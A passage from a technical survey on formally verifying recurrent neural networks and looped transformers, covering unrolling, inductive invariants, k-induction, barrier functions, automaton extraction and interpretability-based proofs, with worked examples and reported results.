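Longer sequences again reduce the success rate, since a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. Width also affects the success rate. With 128 units, splitting made verification succeed for at most 6 of the 50 pen-stroke inputs at any sequence length.

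These counts aren't comparable with Prover's percentages. Lin and Hong increased the allowed change in increments of 0.001, so a success in the last column may mean only that the certified radius is 0.001 larger than before. The counts don't measure how many inputs the method can certify at a change that a user would care about. Lin and Hong also compare their method only with the unsplit bounds, so whether it outperforms Prover is unclear.

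Other methods improve the over-approximation itself. Lin and Hong put Cert-RNN (2021) in this group, along with reachability analysis based on star sets, the geometric shapes that NNV uses for feedforward networks. Neither approach selects particular steps for extra work. POPQORN's results are now mostly of historical interest, but newer methods still start from its bounds.

### When a fixed horizon is enough

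Some systems can only run for a limited number of steps. One classifier that Ryou and colleagues verified reads at most six seconds of motion-sensor data, in half-second windows. A controller may have to complete its task within a set number of moves, and a language model may accept only a limited number of tokens. If the unrolling reaches that limit, the proof covers everything the system can do. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a time limit also makes verification decidable for piecewise-linear agents and environments.

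It is difficult to verify a network unrolled all the way to the limit. A recurrent model with only 64 stored values and GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens would unroll into a network with more than 131,000 recurrent units. Among the experiments above with published success rates, the longest sequences have 45 steps.

For some properties, a finite horizon can also settle a question about unlimited time. Suppose a controller should eventually bring a pendulum upright. If every possible run gets there within 20 steps, the property is proved, whatever happens later. A finite run can disprove the property if the environment and the network's state both return to exactly the values they had earlier, without the pendulum having been upright in between, because the same loop can then repeat forever. Hosseini and colleagues search for such loops with their exact encoding, because an over-approximation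 could contain a loop that the real system never enters.

For a property that must hold at every step, such as an output that always stays below 16, a finite run can only provide a counterexample. Proving the property also requires checking that no new states can appear after the horizon. If the accumulator's total is capped at 10, its possible values range from 0 to 3 after one step, 0 to 6 after two, 0 to 9 after three and 0 to 10 after four. The fifth step adds no new values, so no later step can either, and the output always stays below 16. The original accumulator never passes this check because its range grows by 3 at every step.

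In fixed-width arithmetic, every network eventually stops reaching new states, but this may take far more steps than unrolling can handle. In exact arithmetic, the check may never succeed, even for a well-behaved network. If the accumulator halves its old total before adding the input, its largest possible values are 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on. They never reach 6, but every step adds new values, so no finite number of steps completes the proof.

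## Proving a property for every step with an inductive invariant

For the accumulator that halves its old total, a short argument about a single step covers every step at once. The update is

vₜ = max(0, vₜ₋₁/2 + xₜ), with v₀ = 0

and every input lies between −3 and 3. If the stored value is at most 6 before a step, it is at most 6/2 + 3 = 6 afterwards. Since it starts at 0, it stays at or below 6 however long the network runs, and an output of 16 is impossible. The condition v ≤ 6 is an inductive invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every allowed step preserves it.

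### Three checks about a single step

A condition I on the state proves that a forbidden output never occurs if it passes three checks:

1. I holds in the initial state.
2. If I holds before an allowed step, it also holds after that step.
3. No allowed step from a state that satisfies I produces the forbidden output.

Each check involves at most one step, so a feedforward verifier can carry it out. The first check usually only requires inserting the initial values. The query for the second contains one copy of the network, with the old state as an ordinary input between 0 and 6 and the new input between −3 and 3. The forbidden condition is a new state above 6. The third check uses the same network and inputs, but forbids an output of 16 or more. Each query about the accumulator contains a single ReLU unit, whereas unrolling it to 100 steps would require 100 units.

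The hard part is finding I. No algorithm can always find a suitable invariant, even when one exists. If a candidate fails the second or third check, the property may still be true, and another candidate may prove it.

### Limits that grow with time

The original accumulator adds each input to its entire old total, so the total can grow by 3 at every step and no fixed upper limit passes the second check. Jacoby and colleagues handle such networks with limits that depend on time. Their tool, RnnVerify, builds a "snapshot" of the network at an unspecified step t. The snapshot takes the stored value as a free input and t as an extra input, and the invariant limits the stored value as a function of t.

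For the accumulator, the invariant is v ≤ 3(t − 1) before step t. It passes all three checks:

1. Before step 1, the stored value is 0 and the limit is 3 · 0 = 0.
2. If v ≤ 3(t − 1) and the new input is at most 3, the new value is at most 3t, which is the limit before step t + 1.
3. If t is at most 5, the stored value is at most 12 and the output at most 15, so it can't reach 16.

The snapshot has only one more input than a single copy of the network, regardless of the horizon. It is an over-approximation because the stored value can take any value within the limit, including ones that no run produces at that step.

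RnnVerify finds invariants by filling in a template, v ≤ α(t − 1), and a matching one for the lower limit. With one recurrent unit, it can find α by binary search. If the second check fails, α is too small, and if only the third fails, α is too large. Starting from a range of 0 to 8, the search would first try α = 4, which is too large because it allows an output of 4 · 4 + 3 = 19 at step 5. It would then try 2, which is too small because the first step can already store 3. The next value, 3, works.

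The search is harder when a layer has several units, because their limits depend on each other. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − x), and its limit is v₁ ≤ 8(t − 1). If v₂ is always 0, each step adds at most 3 and the limit holds. If v₂ can be as large as 2(t − 1), the new value at step 4 can reach 24 + 6 + 3 = 33, which exceeds the limit of 8 × 4 = 32. RnnVerify therefore uses a mixed-integer linear program to choose all of a layer's limits together. If the resulting invariant is too weak, RnnVerify requires tighter limits and solves the program again.

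### How well this worked on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to distinguish 20 speakers. Each network had about 220 neurons, two to eight of them recurrent. For 25 inputs and every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, they tried to prove that changing each number in the input by at most 0.01 could not make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first.

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 properties (67%) and could not settle the rest. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest 95 minutes. The table shows how many of the 25 properties RnnVerify proved for each network at four horizons, and the average time per query at 20 steps.

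| Recurrent units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Time at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9 s |
| 2, then 2 in a second layer | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 s |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 264 s |
| 4, then 2 in a second layer | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 24 s |
| 4, then 4 in a second layer | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 8 s |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 71 s |

The method makes it practical to verify long horizons. On a smaller network, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds for the 180-step query on which RNSVerify had timed out. But it proved much less as the number of recurrent units grew, and with eight units it mostly failed from the third step on. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this to the linear limits, which keep growing while the real values usually level off.

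The properties were also easier to prove than full robustness. They covered only the second-ranked speaker, and each test sequence repeated a single vector of 40 numbers instead of following a real recording.

Methods that follow sets of states from step to step have become faster too. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports speedups over earlier methods of 10 times for exact analysis and 100 to 5,000 times for over-approximations.

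### Limits that stay the same at every step

A limit that grows with time can usually prove a property only up to a horizon, because it eventually becomes too large to exclude the forbidden output, even if the network itself is well behaved. For the halving accumulator, α must be at least 3 because the first step can store 3. With α = 3, the limit before step 10 is 27, which allows an output of 27/2 + 3 = 16.5, so the template can prove the property for nine steps but not for ten.

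A proof for every step needs a fixed set of states that no allowed step can leave. For the halving accumulator, the limit v ≤ c passes the second check if c/2 + 3 ≤ c, which holds when c is at least 6. Any c from 6 to 25 also passes the third check. The original accumulator would need c + 3 ≤ c, which is impossible. In general, the update has to shrink the old state enough to offset what the new input adds.

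A limit with some slack leaves room for rounding errors. With c = 7, a step leads to at most 6.5, so errors of up to 0.5 per step can't break the invariant. They also can't build up over a long run, because the second check covers every stored value up to 7. A limit of c = 6 leaves no room for these errors.

For LSTMs, *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) derives a condition that guarantees the state stays bounded when the inputs are bounded. This alone doesn't prove safety, since the bound may be too loose to exclude the forbidden outputs. Other work looks for suitable sets directly. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, compute invariants in the form of polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces, and *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) concerns invariant boxes for state-space models. Hosseini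 and Lomuscio describe what they say is the first sound algorithm for verifying agents controlled by recurrent networks over an unlimited number of time steps.

Fixed invariants have worked well for feedforward networks that control a system step by step. The network has no state, but its output changes the system and therefore the network's next input. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) studies controllers that steer an object through a two-dimensional maze. The candidate invariant is a rectangle of positions that contains the starting area and lies inside the safe area, so the only remaining check is that every step from inside the rectangle ends inside it.

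Zhou and Tripakis split this check between two tools. A neural network verifier bounds the controller's outputs for a small rectangle of positions. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, then checks whether any output within those bounds can move the object out of the invariant. If the check is inconclusive, their program cuts the rectangle into smaller ones and tries again.

This check took at most 5.2 seconds for each of 18 controllers, the largest with two layers of 1,024 neurons. Z3 alone timed out after an hour on every controller with more than 56 neurons per layer. The candidate rectangle was an invariant for 17 of the controllers. For the other, the program proved that the object can leave the rectangle in one step from some position inside it, which doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. Each position in this example is only two numbers, and people chose the rectangle by hand.

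### True properties that fail the second check

The simplest candidate for an invariant is the property itself, but a true property often fails the checks. Zhou and Tripakis describe a counter s that starts at 0, goes up by 1 at each step, and returns to 0 after 3. Suppose the property is that s is never 5. This is true, since s only takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. But it fails the second check, which covers every state that satisfies the candidate, including states that no run reaches. One such state is s = 4, which satisfies "s is not 5" but is followed by 5.

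Strengthening the candidate to exclude 4 fixes this. The condition 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 passes, because 0, 1 and 2 lead to 1, 2 and 3, and 3 leads back to 0. It also implies that s is never 5. A stronger candidate can be easier to prove because the second check then starts from a stronger assumption about the old state.

Another method, k-induction, keeps the original property but assumes that it held for the last k states instead of only the last one. A separate check covers the first k states. For the counter, k = 2 is enough, because a violation would need two permitted states followed by 5. The second would have to be 4, but no state leads to 4, since 3 leads to 0.

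The required k can grow quickly. If the property is that s is never 10, the unreachable sequence 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 satisfies it for six states before reaching 10, so the proof needs k = 7. The stronger invariant 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 still needs only k = 1. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) explains that the query for a neural network contains k + 1 copies of the network. These copies bring back some of the computational burden of unrolling, although a successful proof covers runs of any length.

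Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used k-induction on Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora has one hidden layer with 48 ReLU units and reads statistics about its last ten decisions. They wanted to prove that Aurora eventually raises the sending rate if network conditions stay excellent, and eventually lowers it if conditions stay poor. To prove this kind of property, the verifier has to rule out k consecutive steps without the desired action, starting from any state.

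The first proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The second needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours, already a long time for such a small network. Both proofs hold for infinite runs.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A single function can also define an invariant. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) defines a barrier function B, for systems that change in steps, as one that is at most 0 in every initial state, is positive in every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next. The states where B ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe state.

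One of their examples has two state variables, and each step changes (x₁, x₂) to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). Initially, x₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55. In the unsafe states, x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. The barrier function is

B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5

B is at most −0.0375 in the initial states and at least 0.0625 in the unsafe ones. Each step divides x₁² + x₂² by 10,000, so B never increases.

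For the halving accumulator, with stored values of 16 or more as the unsafe states, a ReLU network with one unit, ReLU(v − 6), can serve as the barrier function. It meets the third condition because it stays at 0 as long as v is at most 6, and above 6 it shrinks at every step, since v/2 + 3 is less than v. The function v − 6 without the ReLU does not meet this condition, because it increases when v goes from 0 to 3.

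A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles to a resting point. V is zero at that point, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If the accumulator's input is always 0, V = v is a Lyapunov function because each step halves v. The states where V is below a given value also form an invariant.

For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to act as B or V. Training only shows that the conditions hold for the states in the training data, so a verifier still has to check the result, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) reported that exact solvers could handle only 20 to 30 neurons in two or three hidden layers, while its own method scaled to hundreds of neurons per layer.

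The verifier α,β-CROWN can now check such functions directly. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, combine the controller, the system and the learned function V into one computation. The verifier then tries to prove, for every state in a box, that

V(next state) < 0.9 · V(state) + 10⁻⁶

The condition would be false at the resting point without the last term, because both values of V are 0 there. Including the term means that the proof guarantees a decrease only where V is larger than 10⁻⁵. If the verifier finds a violation, the developer can add that state to the training data and train again.

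Such tolerances can hide real gaps. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five earlier methods, four of which learn their functions, on 51 systems. The methods verified 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of these results held under exact conditions.

### Invariants that language models propose

Finding an invariant takes insight, but a verifier can check one mechanically. If the verifier is sound, a language model can therefore propose invariants without anyone having to trust the model. Donaldson (2026), a researcher in formal methods and software testing, calls this combination "a marriage made in heaven" and says language models have become very good at producing invariants and proofs.

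Most of this work is about ordinary programs. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that starts with x = 1 and an arbitrary y. While x is at most 10, the loop sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The task is to prove that y is below 10 when the loop ends. A language model proposed the invariant "y = 0, and either x = 1 or x + y = 11". The first part is wrong because y can start at any value, so the tool discarded it and kept the second. After the loop, x is at least 11, so y = 11 − x is at most 0.

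With its best model, the tool solved 431 of 499 problems, although 14 of those proofs assume that integers never overflow. It solved 75 problems without a language model, by testing simple comparisons between variables and constants. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) reports a 99.5% success rate with a similar method, while *Quokka* (2025), which tested nine models, found much room for improvement on difficult cases. *CIll* (2026) automates the strengthening step. When a candidate fails the second check, the language model receives the state that caused the failure, such as s = 4 in the example of the counter, and proposes a condition to exclude it.

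Language models can also propose barrier and Lyapunov functions. On the 100 systems in Taheri and colleagues' BarrierBench, Claude Sonnet 4 found functions that passed verification for 41 systems from a single prompt, and for 90 when it received similar solved examples and feedback from the checker. However, the checker sometimes uses Taylor approximations, so some of these results may not be exact proofs.

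Cao and colleagues require exact conditions and use the proof assistant Lean when automatic solvers fail. Their system verified 81 of 105 cases, compared with 63 when using only first proposals. It verified 66 of the 80 systems from earlier publications but only 15 of the 25 they added, most of which have at least five state variables.

None of these six projects uses a language model to propose an invariant of a neural network, and there seems to be no published example of this yet. Adding this step to existing tools would be easy, since RnnVerify's queries could check any proposed condition that consists of linear inequalities. But good invariants may be much harder to propose for neural networks than for programs. The variables in a program usually have names and a clear purpose, and the systems in BarrierBench have at most eight state variables. A recurrent language model's state can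 contain thousands of numbers, and usually nobody knows what each represents.

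## Verifying a simpler model extracted from the network

Finding an invariant is hard when nobody knows what the numbers in a state represent. An alternative is to build a simpler model that behaves like the network, verify that model exactly, and then account for any differences between the two. For recurrent networks, the simpler model is usually a finite automaton. If the automaton has few states, a computer can quickly check it for inputs of every length. The result also holds for the network if the automaton accepts every input that the network accepts, which is the hard part to show.

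### Learning an automaton by asking questions

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton through two kinds of queries. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, which takes one run of the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton accepts the same strings as the network and, if not, returns a string on which they differ.

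Suppose the network accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s that do not contain 000. It accepts the empty string and 0, but if we append 00 to each, it accepts 00 and rejects 000. The automaton therefore needs different states for the empty string and for 0. More membership queries of this kind lead to four states. One is for strings that contain 000, and the other three are for strings without 000 that end in no 0s, exactly one 0 or exactly two 0s.

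Equivalence queries are much harder to answer. Weiss and colleagues divide the network's state space into regions and treat each region as a state of a second automaton. Their program runs both automata on the same strings. When a single region corresponds to two different states of the L\* automaton, the program takes a continuation that should separate those states and runs the network on the resulting strings. If the network's results contradict the L\* automaton, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the program splits it.

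This worked well on simple languages. The program recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. It also recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. A method from 1996 divides the range of each number in the state into equal intervals, so a state of 50 numbers has at least 2⁵⁰ regions. This older method failed to produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds for networks that the new program handled in 30 seconds.

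The program also exposed networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network had classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly as valid or invalid email addresses. Within seconds, the program found that the network wrongly accepted 25.net and 5x.nem. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds. But the program could not extract a useful automaton from this network. The last automaton it proposed had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training strings.

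### Searching for violations while learning

Checking one property of a network doesn't require an automaton that describes everything the network does. In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) therefore check the property on every automaton that L\* proposes. They specify the property as another automaton, which accepts only the permitted strings. For a network that recognises XML documents, the specification could require every opening tag to be followed eventually by a closing tag of the same name.

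The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Search exhaustively for a string that the proposed automaton accepts and the specification forbids.
2. If there is one, run the network on it. If the network accepts the string, the violation is real and the procedure stops. If not, the proposed automaton is wrong, and L\* uses the string to correct it.
3. If there is no such string, draw random strings and check that the automaton accepts all those that the network accepts. If one fails, L\* uses it as a correction. If none fails, report that the property holds.

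A violation can also point to a more general fault. The string `<book><author></author><author></book>` breaks the XML rule because nothing closes the second author tag. If the automaton returns to the same state after reading `<author></author>`, repeating those tags should produce more violations. Running the network on a few of these longer strings shows whether the network has the same fault.

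An earlier version of the work, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), covered 30 networks and 138 specifications. Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude that combining learning and checking finds short counterexamples quickly and has advantages over both random testing alone and extracting a complete automaton first. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a variant that learns the set of violations directly. If the learned set contains any strings, the network definitely violates the property, but an empty set only gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

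### What random testing can guarantee

A violation found in this way is certain, because the network itself has accepted the forbidden string. A report that the property holds is less certain, because it depends on comparing the network with the automaton. If the network uses exact arithmetic, no algorithm can always decide whether the two are equivalent, since Bollig's theorem rules this out even when the automaton accepts no strings.

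*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) extends the result to ReLU networks and automata that assign a probability to each string. It also shows that a weaker comparison is decidable: whether the two models' probabilities for any string differ by more than a given amount c. An algorithm can compare the probabilities string by string until the strings checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in each model. Every remaining string has a probability of at most c in both models, so the difference cannot exceed c. However, long texts all have tiny probabilities, so two language models could pass this test and still assign different probabilities to almost every text.

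In practice, researchers compare the two models on random strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw

N = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

strings, where ε is the error probability they are willing to tolerate and γ is the risk that the test misses a larger one. For ε = γ = 0.0005, the numerator is about 8.29 and the denominator is 0.0000005, so N is about 16.6 million.

This is more than necessary for a test that stops at the first error. If errors have probability at least ε, the probability that none of the N strings reveals one is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. This bound falls below γ once N exceeds ln(1/γ)/ε, about 15,200 here. The 2020 version also gives a similar formula, in which each later check uses more strings to keep the total risk over all checks within γ. The first check needs about 16,600 strings.

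Both formulas bound only the probability of an error on strings drawn from the test distribution. By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues choose each letter uniformly at random and end the string with a fixed probability after each letter. If that probability is 5%, the average length is 19, and the probability that a string has more than 1,000 letters is about 5 × 10⁻²³. The flawed filter that accepts everything after 1,000 occurrences of one word would therefore almost certainly pass the test.

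Short strings can be just as rare if they need a particular structure. With 26 letters and two brackets to choose from, a random ten-symbol string is ((((())))) about once in 300 trillion attempts, but an attacker can write it deliberately.

Sampling from real traffic would make the guarantee more relevant, but the guarantee would still allow errors. If a filter receives a million messages a day, an error probability of 0.0005 means 500 errors a day. The guarantee also no longer holds if the traffic changes.

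These comparisons have missed errors. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) used learned automata to choose better test strings and found counterexamples to automata that other techniques had produced. Weiss and colleagues report that in one case their own comparison, which does not rely on random strings, accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

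### Translating transformers into weighted automata

An automaton that only accepts or rejects is a poor surrogate for a language model, which assigns probabilities to texts. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) proposed weighted automata instead. A weighted automaton has a number on every transition. To find the value of a string, it multiplies the numbers along each path that reads the string and adds the products.

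The proposal first rewrites an attention layer as a recurrence. For a given final token, attention computes a weighted average of the values at all positions. A recurrence can compute the same average one token at a time if it stores the total weight and the average so far. Suppose two tokens have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 2. After the first token, the total is 1 and the average is 10. After the second, the total is 4 and the average is ¼ · 10 + ¾ · 2 = 4, which is what attention computes. The paper's formula then divides by the total weight again, which gives 1 here instead of 4. Removing that division fixes the construction.

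A more serious limitation is that the weights depend on the final token, so the recurrence cannot start until that token is available. In the paper's one-layer model, the recurrence could get around this by storing a separate total and average for every possible final token. This does not work in deeper layers, where the weights depend on the whole preceding text.

The proposal then converts the recurrence into a weighted automaton. It builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the beginning followed by the ending. If the table has rank r, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, an automaton with r states computes the same function. For a function that counts the letter *a*, each entry is the count in the beginning plus the count in the ending, so the rank is 2 and two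 states are enough for strings of any length.

Nobody knows the rank of such a table for a real language model, so the method uses a low-rank approximation. The error bound for individual strings covers only strings up to the maximum length used in the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table already has about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

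Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a language model's output distribution is close to that of a known automaton. They state a theorem that the test accepts every model below a certain distance and rejects every model above it. No finite number of samples can achieve this for models arbitrarily close to the threshold, so the test needs a gap between the distances at which it must accept and those at which it must reject.

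The proposal so far consists of theorems and algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on real transformers, because the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the strings.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Understanding the algorithm can shorten a proof about the network, because it shows which cases the proof can treat together.

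Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 transformers with about 8,300 parameters each. Each model has one attention layer and no feedforward layers, and should output the largest of four input numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers found that attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number, and that the model then copies the number it attends to most.

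They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The table compares three of their 102 proof strategies.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

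The second strategy works because attention computes an average. For each input, there are simpler inputs that keep its largest and last numbers and fill the other places with at most one other number from the original. If the model is right on these simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. This reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million. However, an accuracy of 95.3% leaves nearly 790,000 inputs that the model might get wrong, so the result is much weaker than a proof that a property holds for every input.

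A wrong explanation weakens the bound but cannot make the proof invalid, because the proof uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations.

The main obstacle to verifying larger models this way is that small unexplained errors add up. Gross and colleagues could replace the product of several weight matrices with a much simpler matrix with little error. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became useless.

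Recurrence could make this much worse, because the same unexplained error can enter at every step. Suppose each step adds an error of at most 0.01. If the update carries old errors forward unchanged, the bound on the total error after 100 steps is 1. If it enlarges them by 10% per step, the bound is almost 1,400. If it halves them at each step, the bound never exceeds 0.02.

### Checking one circuit with a logic solver

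A circuit is a part of a network that performs a particular task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used a logic solver to verify circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the circuits had three and six connections, and the proofs covered all 128 inputs for each task. They showed that each circuit makes the right choice, ignores irrelevant changes to the text and needs every one of its connections. They also showed that the choice stays the same when each number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01. Running each circuit on all 128 inputs could show that it makes the right choice, but not that the choice withstands every such change, because there are infinitely many possible vectors.

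Somani then tried a model the size of GPT-2 small (roughly 124 million parameters). Encoding its attention directly was intractable because the formulas multiply unknowns together across vectors of 768 numbers. Somani therefore removed the model's normalisation layers and replaced the learned attention pattern in selected heads with short programs that choose tokens by identity and position. The final circuit for quotation marks has three connections and one such head. The solver-based method verified the same four properties for 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds.

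This proof covers only the rebuilt circuit on those prompts. The full model has other ways of reaching the same answer. When Somani disabled the two attention heads originally selected for the task, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. A proof about the circuit therefore doesn't establish what the whole model will do, although the rebuilt model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly when Somani ran it.

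Brackets were harder, even though the task is almost the same. Small circuits handled every prompt used to select them, but on new prompts they got 247 of 256 right in one trial and 255 of 256 in another. The only bracket circuit that passed a new test of 512 prompts had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads.

### What an explanation of a recurrent state would need

Gross et al. and Somani verified transformers on finite sets of inputs, but an explanation of a recurrent model would have to remain valid however many steps the model runs. Suppose a model tracks how many brackets are open, up to 20, and researchers find a direction in its state (a weighted sum of the stored numbers) that seems to hold this count. To use this in a proof, they would need to show that an opening bracket raises the stored value by 1, a closing bracket lowers it by 1 and other symbols leave it unchanged,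 each within a known error.

If that error is 0.01 per step and the model never corrects it, the stored value could be off by 0.5 after 50 steps, and rounding might then give the wrong count. If each step also halves the existing error, the stored value always stays within 0.02 of the true count, and this bound is an inductive invariant.

The explanation also has to cover the rest of the state. A rare symbol might set a value in some other direction, and that value might change the count or the output hundreds of steps later. Researchers who study only typical texts could easily miss this. A proof must bound the values in every other direction and their effect on the count and the output.

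All of this is known for the attention recurrence of Agarwal and colleagues, because people designed its state and update rule. It is harder to work out for trained models. Gross and colleagues mention work by Michaud and colleagues that automatically derives programs from trained recurrent networks, but those networks have only two-dimensional states.

One of the bracket networks that Weiss and colleagues trained classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, and the automata extracted from it tracked nested brackets to a depth of eight. The extraction program then found a deeply nested string with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, which contradicted the plausible explanation that the network's state counted open brackets.

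## Transformers that repeat their layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times in a single pass. How much a verifier can prove about it depends mainly on what limits the number of loops.

### One pass, step by step

A typical pass has four stages:

1. Input layers turn each token into a vector and process the vectors once.
2. A block of layers transforms the vectors, and its output becomes its own next input.
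3. After each loop, a stopping rule determines whether the block runs again. The simplest rule is a fixed number of loops.
4. Output layers turn the final vectors into a prediction of the next token.

In many designs, the block also receives the original vectors again in every loop. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, calls this recall. The update then has the same form as in a recurrent network,

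hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, x)

except that t counts loops instead of tokens, and x is the same every time.

Dehghani and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with the Universal Transformer, which repeats one shared layer. One version lets each token stop after a different number of loops. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues scaled the approach up with Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has two input layers, a repeated block of four layers and two output layers. They trained it with an average of 32 loops, for an effective depth of 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and ran it with up to 64 loops.

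Later models use fewer loops. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes a literature summary by Anthropic's model Claude Fable, in which Ouro (2025) uses four loops and Loopie (July 2026) uses two. Loopie has 20 billion parameters and was the largest published looped model at the time. According to the summary, researchers had long found that adding parameters works better than adding loops for the same amount of computation.

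### A fixed number of loops

Zhou and Lu (2026) note in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that a block of p layers run L times unrolls into a transformer with pL layers. For a fixed number of tokens, verifying the looped model therefore means verifying an ordinary network of fixed depth, so looping does not introduce undecidability.

Repeating a block makes the verification query larger. The copies of the block share their weights but not their inputs, so the same ReLU unit can be on in the third loop and off in the fourth. A block with 1,000 ReLU units has 32,000 on/off choices after 32 loops. Bound propagation also loses precision with every loop, as it does with every step of an unrolled recurrent network.

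As with limits on input length, a query that gives the loop count in binary can be far harder than its length suggests. Verification is then PSPACE-hard for ReLU blocks, even if the query allows only one input, because a ReLU block can carry out one step of any machine with polynomial memory, storing each bit as 0 or 1. Such a machine either finishes within exponentially many steps or never does. A loop count with polynomially many digits covers that many steps, so the final output gives the machine's answer. The loop counts in published language models, from 2 to 64, are far smaller.

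### A stopping rule with a cap

A model with a stopping rule can use a different number of loops for each input. Suppose a model starts with v = 0 and replaces v with v/2 + x in each loop, where x is the input and lies between 0 and 4. It stops as soon as a loop changes v by at most 0.5, then outputs v.

| Input x | Loops | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | x |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | 2 | 1.5x |
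| Above 1, up to 2 | 3 | 1.75x |
| Above 2, up to 4 | 4 | 1.875x |

The output jumps when the number of loops changes, from 1.5 at x = 1 to about 1.77 at x = 1.01. A ReLU network with a fixed number of loops has no such jumps.

Suppose a query allows inputs from 0.9 to 1.01 and forbids outputs above 1.6. After two loops the value is at most 1.515, so a verifier that assumed two loops would report the property as proved. The property is false, because every input above 1 triggers a third loop.

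A sound verifier has to consider every possible stopping time. For each number r up to the cap, it can check whether some allowed input makes the model stop after exactly r loops and produce a forbidden output. Each check is a query about a finite network, so the cap keeps the problem decidable. With a cap of 64, the 64 queries contain 2,080 copies of the block in total. A single query with 64 copies also works if the copies after the stopping point pass the state on unchanged.

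Separate stopping decisions for each token are much harder to verify. With 100 tokens and up to four loops each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ combinations of stopping times, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Good bounds can rule out many of them, but the verifier can't list them all.

### Loops without a cap

If nothing limits the number of loops, checking a looped transformer can be undecidable even for a single input. The model might run forever on that input, and no algorithm can always tell in advance whether it will. A recurrent network takes one step per input symbol, so checking it on a single input only requires running it.

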